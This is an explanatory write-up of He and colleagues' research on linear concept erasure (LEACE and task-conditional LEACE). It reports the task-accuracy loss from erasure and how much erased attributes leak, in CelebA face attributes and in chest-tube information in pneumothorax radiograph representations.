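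Shifting a whole group's scores keeps their order within the group but changes how they compare with the other group's scores. The shift brings scores closer together for pairs that follow the association, such as a male professor and a woman in another job. It moves scores further apart for pairs that go against the association, such as a female professor and a man in another job.

If scores are normally distributed with the same variance in all four groups, and the task AUROC within each attribute group is A, He and colleagues' formulas for positive β become

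AUROC for pairs that follow the association = Φ((1 − β)Φ⁻¹(A)),

AUROC for pairs that go against it = Φ((1 + β)Φ⁻¹(A)).

If β = 0.77 and A = 0.90, then Φ⁻¹(A) is about 1.28. The AUROC is then Φ(0.23 × 1.28) ≈ Φ(0.29) ≈ 0.62 for pairs that follow the association, and Φ(1.77 × 1.28) ≈ Φ(2.27) ≈ 0.99 for the reverse pairs.

The gain doesn't make up for the loss, because pairs that follow the association are more common. In the chest-radiograph data described below, where β is also 0.77, they make up 39% of all positive-negative pairs, while the reverse pairs make up less than 1%. With these shares, the overall AUROC would fall from 0.90 to 0.79.

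The required shift applies to every linear score of the erased representation, including the unchanged classifier's. Refitting the classifier can't remove the shift, but it can change how well the score separates the task labels within each group.

### Erasing within each task label

He et al. propose a different target, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which makes the covariance between the representations and the attribute zero within each task label (PC₀ = 0 and PC₁ = 0). Of the affine maps that do this, it changes the representations least in mean square. For a binary task and attribute, it removes at most two dimensions. Fitting it requires examples labeled for both the task and the attribute, but it can then be applied to unlabeled examples.

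In the four-group example, both within-task covariances point along x₂. TC-LEACE replaces x₂ with its best linear estimate from x₁, which gives (x₁, 0.4x₁). The unchanged classifier then computes 2.88x₁, so it makes the same decisions as after LEACE fitted on balanced data. It is equally accurate in all four groups, and male and female professors have the same average score.

TC-LEACE gives up overall guardedness. Only the task-mediated part of the covariance remains:

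Cov(r(x), z) = (h₁ − h₀) Cov(r(x), y).

A linear classifier can therefore still predict gender to the extent that profession predicts it. That may be acceptable to someone who wants a classifier to treat men and women in the same profession alike, but not to someone who wants to hide gender altogether. Like LEACE, TC-LEACE does not guarantee that nonlinear classifiers can't recover gender.

### Tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes

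He and colleagues tested the theory on CelebA with 85 pairs of attributes, using one of each pair as the task and the other as the attribute to erase. The strongest association, with β = 0.684, was between smiling and high cheekbones. They used representations from the image networks CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE. They trained all task classifiers on the erased representations, so their accuracy figures describe refitted classifiers, not unchanged ones.

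Conditional leakage was high with every network. Among people with the same task label, attackers who knew that label predicted the erased attribute with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900. They kept 91.5% to 97.3% of their original advantage over chance after LEACE. Most of this leakage was nonlinear. With CLIP, a linear attacker who knew the task label reached an AUROC of 0.579 on average, and 0.619 for the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations.

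For linear task classifiers, the formula accurately predicted the loss of task AUROC from comparisons between attribute groups. Its predictions used only the original representations and were off by 0.0027 to 0.0033 on average. The loss itself averaged 0.011 to 0.014, and 0.031 to 0.039 in the most strongly associated third. Nonlinear task classifiers lost only 0.0006 to 0.0017 in these comparisons, since overall guardedness doesn't constrain them.

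TC-LEACE reduced the linear loss to between 0.0044 and 0.0069 and had slightly less conditional leakage than LEACE. However, after correction for multiple comparisons, the improvement in task performance did not pass the statistical test that He and colleagues had fixed in advance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the third of cases where task and attribute were most strongly associated, in which TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss. Where task and attribute were almost unrelated, it did slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it removes two directions instead of one.

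### Chest tubes in radiographs

The second study concerns a hospital that wants to share representations of chest radiographs for diagnosing pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so the images can also reveal a patient's treatment history. Of the 19,237 images in the CANDID-PTX dataset, 3,196 show a pneumothorax, 1,423 show a tube and 1,253 show both, which gives β = 0.77 and an imputation ceiling of 0.886.

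The table gives AUROCs for representations from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest radiographs. As before, the pneumothorax classifiers learned from the erased representations.

| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
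| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, from the linear pneumothorax score | 0.909 | 0.569 | 0.835 |

After LEACE, an attacker can still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. LEACE would nevertheless pass two common checks, because a linear classifier fails to predict the tube on the fitting data and the attack on the representation alone (0.804) stays below the imputation ceiling.

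LEACE also lowered the linear classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax by 0.176, and 73% of this loss came from comparisons between patients with and without tubes. The formula predicted a loss of 0.146 from these comparisons, but the actual loss was 0.128 because guardedness held only approximately on new patients. Treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. TC-LEACE reduced the total loss to 0.042, with about the same conditional leakage as LEACE.

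The last row of the table shows leakage through the classifier's output. After LEACE, the linear pneumothorax score barely predicted tubes, with an AUROC of 0.569. The nonlinear score, from a classifier trained on the same erased representations, predicted them with an AUROC of 0.880. The nonlinear classifier diagnosed pneumothorax more accurately, and an accurate diagnosis is a strong predictor of who has a tube. Leakage through the output therefore depends heavily on which classifier someone trains after erasure.

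Some of the linear leakage within a diagnosis comes from estimation error. Only about 100 of the images used to fit each eraser showed a tube without a pneumothorax, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions precisely. Among patients without a pneumothorax, the linear attacker did better after TC-LEACE (AUROC 0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). To remove this error, He and colleagues also fitted the erasers on the images that the attacker targeted. The linear attacker's AUROCs for patients without and with a pneumothorax were then 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The nonlinear attacker still reached 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE.

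An eraser that uses each patient's attribute label increased conditional leakage. He et al. tested a method that subtracts the mean difference between patients with and without tubes, which for a binary attribute is essentially oracle LEACE. Across three networks, it raised the nonlinear attacker's AUROC within a diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 over the original representations. With BiomedCLIP, a network trained on biomedical images and text, the AUROC rose from 0.803 to 0.946. Ordinary LEACE can't add information in this way because it computes its output from the representation alone. The label-based method shifts each vector according to the patient's attribute, and a nonlinear classifier can learn to detect that shift.
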